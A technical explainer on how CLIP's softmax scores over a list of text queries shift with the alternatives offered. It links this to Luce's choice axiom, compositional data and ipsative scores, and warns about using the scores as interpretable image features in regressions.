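# How softmax scores over a list of text queries depend on the alternatives offered, and what this means for interpretable image features

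## How a model scores an image against a list of text queries

A vision-language model is a neural network that represents images and texts in a common form, which makes it possible to measure how well any text fits any image. One of the most widely used is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. A user supplies an image and a list of short texts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and gets back one number for each text. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and most people call them probabilities. Each text is a query, and the list is the query set.

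Most users are sorting pictures into categories, so they want only the best-fitting query. Some researchers keep all the scores and treat them as measurements of the picture, such as how sad it is, how bright it is, or how likely it is to show a family. Scores used this way are hard to interpret because each one is calculated from the whole list of queries.

### Training on matching pairs

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), a study of automatic grading for image captions, used a version in which both vectors have 512 entries. Before training, the outputs of the two networks are unrelated. Training aligns them, so that a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" produce vectors that point in similar directions.

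OpenAI trained the model on 400 million images from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. The team collected the pairs using about 500,000 search terms, taking at most 20,000 pairs per term, and trained the model in batches of 32,768 pairs. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts came with a given image. The computer calculates the similarity of every image in the batch to every text, which makes about a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are genuine. It then adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the genuine pairs and lower that of the others.

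The size of each adjustment depends on a softmax, the same formula that CLIP's users apply later. For each image, the formula divides a total of 1 among all the texts in the batch, so one text's share can rise only if the share of others falls. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the correct text's share. A matching calculation compares each text with all the images. *Language as a Label* (2025), a comparison of several models on photographs of everyday postures, attributes the wide gaps between CLIP-style models' two highest scores to this competition among texts.

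An ordinary image classifier has a fixed set of outputs. A network trained on the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one output for each of 1,000 categories, and anyone who wants another category must find labelled examples and train the network further. Labelling takes a lot of work: more than 25,000 workers annotated 14 million images for the full ImageNet collection. CLIP instead lets users create a category by writing a phrase. Its text encoder turns any short text into a vector of the same length as the image's vector, and the label's score is the sum of the image vector's entries, weighted by the entries of the text vector. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) describes the classes as chosen at the moment of use. Researchers call the procedure zero-shot because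 it works from text descriptions alone, with no training on labelled examples of the task.

A bare word makes a rather poor query because the text beside a picture on the web is seldom a single word. Users therefore put the label into a template such as "a photo of a {label}". Radford and colleagues found that this template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label, and that averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5. Before scoring, the user encodes "a photo of a dog", "a blurry photo of a dog" and so on, then uses the mean of the resulting vectors to represent "dog". *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) calls this common practice. The basic method has hardly changed since 2021. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) still starts from "a photo of" plus the class name and the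 formula below.

### From the image to the shares

Take one image and a query set of *n* queries. The calculation has five steps.

1. The image encoder produces a vector for the picture, and the computer rescales it to length 1. Call the result *v*.
2. The text encoder produces a vector for each query, and the computer rescales these in the same way. Call them *t*₁ to *t*ₙ.
3. For each query, the computer multiplies the entries of *v* by the corresponding entries of *t*ᵢ and adds up the products. The sum is the cosine similarity, *s*ᵢ. It can run from −1 to 1, and it is larger the more nearly the two vectors point the same way. No other query enters into it.
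4. The computer multiplies each cosine similarity by a scale factor α, which is about 100 in CLIP. The product is the logit.
5. The softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, and divides each result by the sum of all of them. The quotient is the softmax share.

As a formula, the share of query *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\alpha\, s_j)}, \qquad s_i = v \cdot t_i .$$

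Many papers divide by a "temperature" τ instead of multiplying by α. The two are equivalent, with τ = 1/α, or about 0.01.

Suppose someone scores a picture against the queries "human", "text" and "fruit", and the cosine similarities are 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18.

| Query | Cosine similarity | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "human" | 0.20 | 20 | about 485 million | 0.665 |
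| "text" | 0.19 | 19 | about 178 million | 0.245 |
| "fruit" | 0.18 | 18 | about 66 million | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to about 729 million, and 485 million divided by 729 million is 0.665. Although the cosines are almost equal, the share for "human" is more than seven times the share for "fruit", which makes the result look decisive.

The values in the example are typical. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine similarity from CLIP, and the values they saw generally ranged from about zero to about 0.4. *Bayesian Fields* (2025), a work on labelling three-dimensional scenes, makes a similar observation. It cautions that within this narrow range a higher cosine indicates a closer match, but does not directly indicate how likely the text and image are to belong together.

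The scale factor α turns these small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in share. At α = 1, the three shares would be 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. At α = 100, each difference of 0.01 between two queries' cosine similarities to the image multiplies the ratio of their shares by *e*. The value of 100 came from training, which adjusted α along with the rest of the network, and it has no independent meaning as a fact about pictures. Hugging Face's current software documentation, *CLIP*, lists a starting value of 2.6592 for the logarithm of α, so α starts at about 14.3. At that value, "human" in the example would have had a share of 0.38. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes the learned scale as capped at 100.

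OpenAI's *CLIP* repository includes two real outputs from the model. In the first, the image is a diagram of CLIP itself and the queries are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The shares are 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. These shares imply that the cosine for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than the one for "a dog". In the second, the image comes from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, and the queries are all 100 category names in the usual template. "Snake" gets 65.3 per cent, "turtle" 12.3 per cent and "sweet pepper" 3.8 per cent. The 95 names below the top five together get about 15 per cent.

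These shares have the form of probabilities, since they are positive and add up to 1. Calibration is a practical test of whether a classifier's shares also behave like probabilities: among predictions with a top share of 0.8, about 80 in 100 should be correct. Levine and colleagues found that a range of CLIP models failed this test. For one open reproduction of CLIP, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over three image collections was 6.3 percentage points. Dividing all logits by a single constant, fitted once on ImageNet, cut the gap to 2.2 points. The best constants for two of the models were about 1.35 and 1.55. In the invented example, a constant of 1.5 lowers the share of "human" from 0.665 to 0.563, though the picture and the list stay the same. Even after this correction, calibration only measures how often the top choice is right over a whole collection of images with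 a given set of classes, so the share of one query on one picture still cannot be read as the chance that the word applies.

### Picking a query and keeping the shares

A classifier needs only the top-scoring query. In the example the answer is "human", and it would still be "human" at a share of 0.40, as long as the other two stayed lower. The softmax is unnecessary here because it never changes the order of the queries. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) leave it out and define the prediction as the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image. The sample program from Hugging Face does apply the softmax, and prints the winning label along with its share, which it calls a "probability".

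To use the softmax scores as measurements, a researcher records 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 as three properties of the picture, repeats this for thousands of pictures, and analyzes the results statistically. For example, *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives* (Badian, Ophir and colleagues, 2023) used 24 such scores, from queries like "a photo of a sad person", to predict suicide risk from people's Facebook images.

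Text-query scores are appealing as features because, unlike the 512 entries of the image vector, each has a name. A regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, may predict well from the vector's entries, but a psychologist or a doctor can't interpret a large weight on entry 317. A large weight on "a photo of a sad person" looks like a finding. It can confirm or contradict a theory, and a reader without any training in machine learning can argue with it. The features also take little work to produce, since nobody has to look at the pictures and rate them, and adding a feature takes one more line of text.

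Machine learning researchers wanted features of this kind before CLIP existed. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave a general design for them in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a set of named concepts, then predicts the outcome from those scores alone. If *g* maps the image *x* to concept scores and *f* maps those scores to the prediction, the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models lost little or no accuracy compared with a standard network. Their error was slightly lower on the x-rays, and they misclassified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for the standard network.

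The design also lets people correct the model's scores. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, she can change that score and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues say that such edits are meaningful only if the scores agree with the true concepts. They could check this agreement because people had labeled the concepts in their training images.

As Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) explain in *CHOQOLATE*, CLIP made those annotations unnecessary because the similarity between an image and a concept's name supplies the score directly. CLIP also removed the built-in check that the annotations provided. The paper points out that CLIP's similarities for related concepts rise and fall together, so "tail" scores high on pictures that show only a cat's face. This problem is in the cosine similarities themselves, so it occurs whatever queries are on the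 list. *CHOQOLATE* doesn't use softmax at this stage, and instead rescales the cosine for each concept separately, using its lowest and highest values in the training images. A concept bottleneck can also take softmax shares as its inputs, but those shares are affected by any errors in the cosines and also depend on the other queries in the list.

The 0.20 for "human" depends only on the picture and the query, whereas the 0.665 also depends on "text" and "fruit", which are in its denominator. Adding a fourth query would have changed it. In OpenAI's sample output, "snake" had nearly the same share, 0.653, but against 99 alternatives rather than two. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.665 reflects the picture and how much reflects the choice of queries.

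## Why one image's scores change when the list changes

Suppose a researcher adds a fourth query, "pet", to the list of "human", "text" and "fruit", and its cosine similarity to the picture is 0.26. The other three cosines stay the same. The exponential of the new logit, 26, is about 196 billion. The old exponentials added up to 729 million, so the denominator of every share becomes about 270 times larger.

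| Query | Cosine similarity | Share without "pet" | Share with "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human" | 0.20 | 0.665 | 0.0025 |
| "text" | 0.19 | 0.245 | 0.0009 |
| "fruit" | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.0003 |
| "pet" | 0.26 | | 0.9963 |

The share of "human" has fallen from two thirds to a quarter of one per cent, although the picture matches the word exactly as well as before. "Human" still has 2.7 times the share of "text". But anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that the picture has almost nothing to do with people.

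### What a new option takes from the others

Let *Z* be the sum of the exponentials over the old list, and *w* the exponential of the new query's logit. The new query's share is *q* = *w*/(*Z* + *w*), which leaves 1 − *q* = *Z*/(*Z* + *w*) for the old queries. If an old query has the exponential *e*ᵢ, its share was *p*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ/*Z*, and it becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{e_i}{Z + w} = \frac{e_i}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z + w} = p_i\,(1 - q).$$

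Adding a query multiplies every old share by the same factor, 1 − *q*, where *q* is the new query's share. In the example, this factor is 0.0037. The same rule applies when several queries are added at once, with *q* as their combined share. Removing a query whose share was *r* divides the remaining shares by 1 − *r*. Rewording a query removes the old wording and adds the new one, so it multiplies all the other shares by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*).

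A new query's share depends on the size of its exponential relative to the existing *Z*. In the example, a query with a cosine of 0.204 would take half. One tied with "human" at 0.20 would take 40 per cent and lower "human" to 0.40, while one at 0.10 would take about three parts in 100,000. But weak queries matter in large numbers. A hundred queries at 0.15 would get only 0.3 per cent each but 31 per cent together, lowering "human" to 0.46.

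*Active Prompt Learning with Vision-Language Model Priors* (2024), on selecting images for people to label, is one of the few papers that put this dependence into their notation. Its formula gives the probability of a class for a given image, prompt and class set, and a note adds that the predicted label also depends on the prompt and class set. In the example, the label changes from "human" to "pet". Adding queries can't change the order of the old ones for a given image, because all their shares shrink by the same factor. It can, however, change how different images rank by a single query's share.

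### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Dividing one share by another cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_k} = \exp\big(\alpha\,(s_i - s_k)\big).$$

The ratio of two queries' scores depends only on those two queries, and its logarithm, the log-ratio, is the difference between their logits. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives and usually trace it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who made it an axiom in a 1959 book. McFadden (1976), in the survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*, describes the axiom roughly as requiring that the relative odds between two options stay the same when further options become available. Luce showed that if the axiom holds, each option can be given a positive value so that the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the sum of the values of all the options on offer.

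If the values are exponentials of logits, Luce's formula is the softmax. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat Luce's rule as equivalent to the multinomial logit, the standard statistical model for choices among several options. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes CLIP's prediction step as a multinomial logistic regression classifier, which uses the same formula. Economists and psychologists had therefore studied how such shares change with the options for about sixty years before CLIP's release.

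The name of the property is a little misleading, since the shares do depend on the alternatives. They must sum to 1, so any share a new option gets must come from the existing options. Under the axiom, each existing option loses an amount proportional to its previous share.

Luce's result also means that dividing separately computed positive scores by their sum causes the same problem, even without the exponential. If a researcher did this with the raw cosines, "human" would fall from 0.35 to 0.24 when "pet" joined the list, and its ratio to "text" would again stay fixed. The exponential and the scale factor only make the fall much steeper.

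The axiom is a hypothesis about how people choose, and it may be wrong. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, explains that researchers can test it only by observing choices from more than one set of options. Testing is unnecessary for CLIP, because the model encodes each query separately and the property then follows from the softmax arithmetic.

Betancourt shows that, under the axiom, the probabilities for a full set of options determine those for every smaller set. A reader who has the shares for the list with "pet" can therefore drop "pet", divide the remaining shares by their sum and recover the original 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Rounding can make the recovered shares inaccurate. If the researcher stored the shares to three decimal places, the file contains 0.002, 0.001 and 0.000 for those three queries, and the same calculation returns 0.667, 0.333 and 0. Calculating the shares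 for a longer list from those for a shorter one also requires the cosine of the added query.

### Red buses, blue buses and near-duplicates

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of a Debussy quartet and two versions of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Later writers replaced the music with transport. In their version, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. As Blavatskyy (2023) summarises the objection, the car's probability should stay at one half, and each bus should get one quarter. Luce's axiom instead keeps the car and the blue bus equally likely. If the two buses are also equally popular, each option gets one third, so the car's share falls from one half to one third.

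McFadden makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles of different colours, and concludes that the problem affects every formula that scores each option separately and uses only those scores. A formula can avoid the problem only if it also accounts for how similar the options are.

McFadden's criticism applies to CLIP's shares. The angle between two queries' text vectors indicates how similar the queries are, but the softmax uses only each query's similarity to the image. If a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with "happy" and 0.24 with "sad", their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding "joyful", also at 0.25, reduces the share for "happy" to 0.42 and the share for "sad" to 0.16.

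| Query | Cosine similarity | Share without "joyful" | Share with "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "happy" | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| "joyful" | 0.25 | | 0.42 |
| "sad" | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Adding "joyful", which means nearly the same as "happy", cuts the shares of both "happy" and "sad" by the same proportion, more than 40 per cent, although the picture has not changed. With five such synonyms on the list, including "happy" itself, "happy" would be at 0.19 and "sad" at 0.07. Adding the synonyms' shares together does not recover the original 0.73 for "happy". "Happy" and "joyful" sum to 0.84, because the longer list counts the evidence for happiness twice.

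A second derivation of the softmax, which Betancourt sets out in detail, helps explain this behaviour. Suppose each option has a fixed baseline value plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a lopsided, bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing each option is exactly its softmax share. In CLIP's case the disturbances would have a scale of 1/α, or about 0.01 in cosine similarity. But the disturbances are unlikely to be independent when options are similar. A commuter who dislikes the blue bus probably dislikes the red one too, and a flaw in the image encoder that raises the score of "happy" on some picture will probably also raise the score of "joyful".

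Proportional loss is sometimes correct. Betancourt notes that a second bus may shorten the wait or provide more seats, in which case it should attract some drivers. For cases where it shouldn't, he suggests either excluding options that are not distinct enough or using a model that doesn't impose proportional loss. Economists have several such models, including the nested logit, which puts similar options into groups. For a list of image queries, either remedy requires deciding which phrases are too alike, and we can't determine that from their cosines to the picture or from their shares. The decision is easy for "happy" and "joyful", but harder for "a photo of a family" and "a photo of children", which overlap without being synonyms.

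### Only differences between logits count

Adding the same constant *c* to every logit multiplies every exponential by *e* to the power *c*. This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the shares stay the same. For example, the shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 whether the cosines are 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, or 0.35, 0.34 and 0.33, or 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03.

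Cosines of 0.35 are near the top of the range that Hessel and colleagues observed, so in the second case all three queries may describe the picture well. In the third case probably none of them does. The shares are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the shares alone can distinguish the two pictures. If the list has only one query, that query gets a share of 1 for every picture.

Betancourt describes the same feature as a redundancy in models of choice. Even exact probabilities determine the underlying values only up to a common shift, so modelers usually pick one option as a reference and state every other value relative to it. A list of *n* queries therefore yields only *n* − 1 independent numbers per image, all of them comparisons between queries.

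The scale factor decides how decisive those comparisons look. At CLIP's value of 100, a gap of 0.01 between two cosines means odds of *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the odds grow quickly with the gap:

| Gap in cosine similarity | Odds | Shares on a list of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 and 0.007 |
| 0.06 | 403 to 1 | 0.998 and 0.002 |

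The last row shows the gap between "pet" and "human". At α = 1, the odds for that gap would have been 1.06 to 1, and adding "pet" would have lowered "human" from 0.34 to 0.25. At α = 100, one of two queries gets a share of 0.99 if its cosine is just 0.046 higher than the other's. Changing a cosine by 0.01, for example by slightly rewording a query, can multiply or divide the odds by 2.7.

### The case for calling the shares probabilities

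The way CLIP learns provides a serious argument that the shares are more than rescaled comparisons. The argument is older than CLIP and appears in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), a DeepMind paper on learning from speech, images, text and simulated environments. Their network learned to pick the true continuation of, say, a recording from a list whose other entries were random samples. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) works through the argument for images and texts.

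This is easiest to follow as a guessing game. Someone takes a picture *x* and its accompanying text, draws *n* − 1 other texts at random from the whole collection, and shuffles all *n*. A player sees the picture and the shuffled list and estimates how likely each text is to be the original. Let *p*(*y*) be the frequency of a text *y* in the whole collection, and *p*(*y*|*x*) its frequency beside pictures like *x*.

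If text *i* is the original, the probability of getting this particular list is *p*(*y*ᵢ|*x*) multiplied by *p*(*y*) for each of the other texts. The shuffle makes all positions equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text *i* is the original is then its product divided by the sum of the *n* such products. Dividing above and below by *p*(*y*₁)*p*(*y*₂)…*p*(*y*ₙ) leaves

$$P(\text{text } i \text{ is the original}) = \frac{r(x, y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x, y_j)}, \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} .$$

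The quantity *r* is the density ratio. If the caption "a photo of a dog" accompanies one in 1,000 pictures overall but one in 10 of the pictures that look like this one, its density ratio for this picture is 100.

The formula has the same form as the softmax, with density ratios in place of exponentials. CLIP's training penalty, averaged over many such lists, is lowest when the model's shares equal these probabilities. A model that reached this minimum would have logits equal to the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant, which cancels when the shares are computed. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that the optimal scores also do not depend on the number of random samples. A model that learned from lists of 32,768 texts could therefore give correct probabilities for a list of three.

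On this reading, 0.665 is the probability that "human" was the picture's original text, given that the original was "human", "text" or "fruit". The (1 − *q*) rule is then ordinary conditional probability. Removing "pet" is equivalent to learning that "pet" was not the original, so the remaining probabilities are divided by 1 − *q*. The shares change with the list because each list sets a different condition. People often use the shares without stating this condition.

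It is unclear how closely CLIP's scores match the density ratio. Gupta and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities between images and texts is strongly preserved across separately trained versions of CLIP. This could be because the models approach a common target or because they share the same faults. The paper also explains why an exact match is unlikely. A cosine can't exceed 1, while density ratios have no general upper limit. And if the vectors have 512 entries, every score must be computed from 512 numbers per image and 512 per text, which may be too few to reproduce the true pattern. The overconfidence that Levine and colleagues measured is further evidence against an exact match, since a true posterior would need no correction.

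Gupta and colleagues prove that training only from images to texts would leave a different arbitrary constant in each image's logits, and that training in both directions, as CLIP does, reduces these to a single constant for the whole model. Even a perfect model trained this way would therefore recover the density ratio only up to an unknown multiplier. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) concludes that such scores can't simply be used in place of the ratio, and changes the training objective to fix the multiplier.

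### Lists that break the conditions

The derivation assumes that exactly one text on the list is the original and that, before the image is seen, every text is equally likely to be it. CLIP's training lists are built to satisfy both conditions, but the lists that users write may violate one or both.

A caption can also describe an image accurately without being the one that came with it. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP* with a photograph of a stop sign, whose caption mentions the sign but not the blue sky or white clouds. Other captions in the same training batch may also mention stop signs and describe the photograph well, but training counts them as wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that such pairs should count as matches. They do no harm when the task is to guess which caption came with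 the photograph, since only one did and the probability is divided among the plausible ones. But they matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the picture contains a stop sign, because an accurate query can still get a low share of the probability.

When two queries both fit an image, the softmax divides the score between them. In *Softmax of similarity scores?*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user imagines a picture of a cat and a dog, scored against "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". Both queries match well, and each gets about 50 per cent. The user objects that both scores should be high, and that softmax makes no sense for finding several things in one image, such as a shoe, a dress and glasses. The objection is correct if the scores are meant to show what is present, but 50 per cent is reasonable if they are meant to show which of two equally apt captions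 came with the picture.

Researchers sometimes use the shares to estimate whether a class is present. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) deals with images that may contain several classes, and takes each softmax share as a first estimate of the probability that the class is present. The method then refines these estimates, which is necessary because the shares sum to 1. No more than one class can exceed 0.5, and ten objects that match equally well get at most 0.1 each. Scoring each query separately with a sigmoid, which turns a single logit into a number between 0 and 1, removes this limit.

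Duplicates interfere with the second condition. On the list of "happy" and "sad", each emotion starts with a probability of one half. Adding "joyful" gives happiness two of the three places, so its prior odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The evidence from the picture still favours happiness by 2.7:1, so the combined odds become 5.4:1, which gives the probability of 0.84 found earlier. A researcher who lists five words for one mood and one for another has in effect assumed that the first mood is five times as common as the second.

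Equal starting probabilities can be wrong even when the list has no duplicates. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.26 for "a photo of a wolf" and 0.25 for "a photo of a dog", which gives "wolf" a share of 0.73. If the picture comes from a collection with 99 dogs for every wolf, the correct odds for "wolf" are 2.7 to 99, or a probability of about 0.03, even if the model has learned the density ratio perfectly. Someone who knows how common each class is can correct for this by multiplying each exponential by the frequency of its class before dividing by the sum. But for queries such as "a photo of a sad person", those frequencies are often what the researcher is trying to find out.

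An incomplete list also breaks the first condition, because it may contain no correct query. The shares still sum to 1, so on a list of three at least one query gets a third or more, whatever the picture shows. This may have happened in the original example. When "pet" is added to the list, the model assigns the three original queries a combined probability of only 0.0037. The earlier 0.665 for "human" was therefore conditional on one of those three being right.

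## What changes when scores are compared across images or used as predictors

Adding a query multiplies each of an image's existing shares by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the new query's share, so the ratios between them stay the same. But *q* differs from one image to the next, so the ratio between two images' shares for the same query can change.

Suppose a researcher scores two images against query A, "a photo of a sad person", and query B, "a photo of a happy person". Image 1 scores 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and image 2 scores 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The researcher then adds query C, "a photo of a dog". The sad person in image 1 is holding a dog, so C scores 0.9 for that image. Image 2 has no dog, so C scores almost zero.

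| | A without C | B without C | A with C | B with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

A still scores four times as high as B in image 1 and a quarter as high in image 2. But A's score in image 1 used to be four times its score in image 2, and now it is less than half. Sorting the pictures by sadness would put the happy person first, even though the pictures and their cosines for "sad" and "happy" haven't changed. C needed a cosine only about 0.024 higher than A's in image 1 to cause this reversal.

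If A's share is *p*₁ in one image and a smaller *p*₂ in another, the order flips when

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_2} < \frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

Here *p*₂/*p*₁ is one quarter, so C has to take a share of more than 0.75 in image 1. If A had started at 0.8 and 0.7, a share above 0.125 would have been enough. A query that took the same share in every image would not change the images' order, because all the A scores would shrink by the same factor.

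### Averages and correlations

The averages in the table shift from a tie to almost three to one in favour of B. If *p* is A's old share and a bar denotes an average over images, the new average is

$$\overline{p(1-q)} = \bar p\,(1-\bar q) - \operatorname{cov}(p, q).$$

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when C scores highest on the images where A was high before C was added. C averages 0.45, and if it scored 0.45 on both images, A and B would each average 0.275. Because C instead gets nearly the whole score on the image where A was high, A's average is 0.135 lower and B's is 0.135 higher.

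Studies of people often average the scores of all the pictures a person has posted. Someone with two pictures like image 1 and one like image 2 averages 0.60 for "sad" and 0.40 for "happy". Adding "dog" to the list changes these averages to 0.12 and 0.28, so the person now appears more happy than sad. A second person, whose pictures contain no dogs and all score 0.30 for "sad", stays at 0.30, which was below the first person's "sad" average and is now above it.

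A correlation with an outcome can change sign in the same way. Suppose four people each have one picture and an invented depression score from 1 to 4.

| Depression score | "Sad" without "dog" | Share of "dog" | "Sad" with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the "sad" score and depression is +1 with the short list but drops to −0.85 with the longer list, because the more depressed people in this sample happen to post more photos of dogs. A researcher who used only the longer list might report that depressed people post fewer sad faces.

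### Proportions in other sciences

Statisticians call sets of non-negative numbers with a fixed total compositional data. Examples include the proportions of minerals in a rock, the amounts a household budgets for each item and the hours of a day spent on each activity. Softmax shares are also compositional data. In the lecture *Compositional Data Analysis*, the statistician John Aitchison traces warnings about such data to an 1897 paper by Karl Pearson on what Pearson called spurious correlation.

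Pearson's concern was ratios with a common denominator. Suppose someone sorts a heap of bones at random into groups of three, and divides the lengths of two bones in each group by the length of the third. The lengths are unrelated, but the two ratios tend to rise and fall together, because an unusually short third bone raises both. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* works out the approximate correlation between such ratios. If *v* is each length's standard deviation divided by its mean, the result is

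$$\rho \approx \frac{v_3^2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2+v_3^2)(v_2^2+v_3^2)}}.$$

When all three lengths are equally variable, this is 0.5.

Softmax shares also have a common denominator, but theirs includes the numerators, which pushes their correlations downward. Since the shares always sum to 1, one share's covariances with all the others must add up to minus its own variance. Every share that varies must therefore correlate negatively with at least one other. Aitchison credits the geologist Felix Chayes with pressing this point about rock compositions from around 1960, and complains that the critics then described the distortion instead of finding a better method.

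Greenacre and Primicerio (2013), in *Compositional Data and Log-ratio Analysis*, show that removing one component can change the sign of the correlation between two others. They take six biological samples, each divided among four fatty acids. Two of the acids have a correlation of 0.357, which becomes −0.139 when a third acid is removed and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1. The removed acid makes up 51.5 per cent of one sample and 2.5 per cent of another, so the rescaling more than doubles some values and hardly changes others. The ratio of the two acids within each sample stays the same.

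Adding small components distorts comparisons between samples less than adding large ones. In a larger collection of 42 samples, Greenacre and Primicerio added 15 rare acids to a list of 25. The additions made up only 3 to 4 per cent of each sample, and a map of the similarities between samples looked almost identical. Similarly, adding a text query distorts comparisons between images when the query takes a large share of the total score for some images and little for others. In CLIP, a difference of a few hundredths in cosine similarity is enough to make the shares vary this much.

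Aitchison turned the problem into a requirement called subcompositional coherence. Two scientists, one with the full list of components and one with only part of it, should reach the same conclusions about the components they have in common. Ratios between components meet this requirement, but shares do not when the scientists compare samples.

He also warns against reading a change in shares as a change in any one component. A planter outside his house contains water, soil and seed in the proportions 3:2:1 in the evening and 6:2:1 in the morning. Rain may have doubled the water from 18 to 36 kilos, wind may have blown away half the soil and seed, or both may have happened in part. The proportions would be the same in each case, so only outside evidence, such as a rain gauge, could show what happened. Likewise, if the odds of "sad" against every other query are twice as high in one picture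 as in another, the cosine for "sad" may be 0.007 higher or all the other cosines may be 0.007 lower, which a researcher can check if the cosines were kept.

### Scores relative to a person's other scores

Psychologists met the same difficulty in questionnaires that ask people to choose between statements or to rank their values. Such a test shows which of a person's traits is strongest. Raymond Cattell coined the word "ipsative" for scores of this kind. Clemans's *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (1966) defines scores as ipsative if they add up to the same constant for every person. Softmax shares meet this definition, with images in place of people.

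Clemans illustrates the effect with ten invented students and four attributes, all on a common scale. He makes each student's scores ipsative by shifting all four by the same amount, chosen so that they total 100. On the first attribute, one student has 58 and another has 50, but the adjustment reverses their order by changing these scores to 23.5 and 29.2. The student with 58 scored even higher on two other attributes, so 58 is below that student's own average. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the four scores within each student.

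One attribute was the same for all ten students, but after the adjustment it varied more than any other, with a standard deviation of 7.29 against 3.65 for the next most variable attribute. An uninformative query can acquire a misleading pattern in the same way. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.20 with every picture, and its only rival has 0.18 with one picture and 0.22 with another. The query's shares are then 0.88 and 0.12, and they differ only because the rival's cosine changed.

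Leaving out the constant attribute before the adjustment also changed the students' order on the other attributes. The student who had ranked first of ten on the first attribute fell to a tie for fourth. Removing a query from the list has the same effect on images, although the arithmetic differs. Clemans subtracts a constant from each person's scores, while softmax divides exponentials by their sum.

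How serious this problem is depends on the test. *It's All Relative*, which analyzed 49 samples of people with both forced-choice and ordinary personality scores, found lower correlations among the forced-choice scores, but the degree of ipsativity varied considerably. *The agreement between ipsative and normative questionnaires using compositional data analysis techniques* notes that clinicians have kept using ipsative questionnaires and are satisfied with them, despite heavy criticism from methodologists. Both groups may be right. Ipsative scores preserve comparisons within a person, so a clinician can use them to see which trait dominates in one patient, but a researcher who correlates a trait with an outcome is comparing people.

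### Shares as inputs to a regression

With only two queries on the list, the scores sum to 1, so if "sad" rises by 0.1, "happy" falls by 0.1. Because their correlations with any outcome are equal in size and opposite in sign, a paper that reports a positive association for one and a negative association for the other has reported the same result twice.

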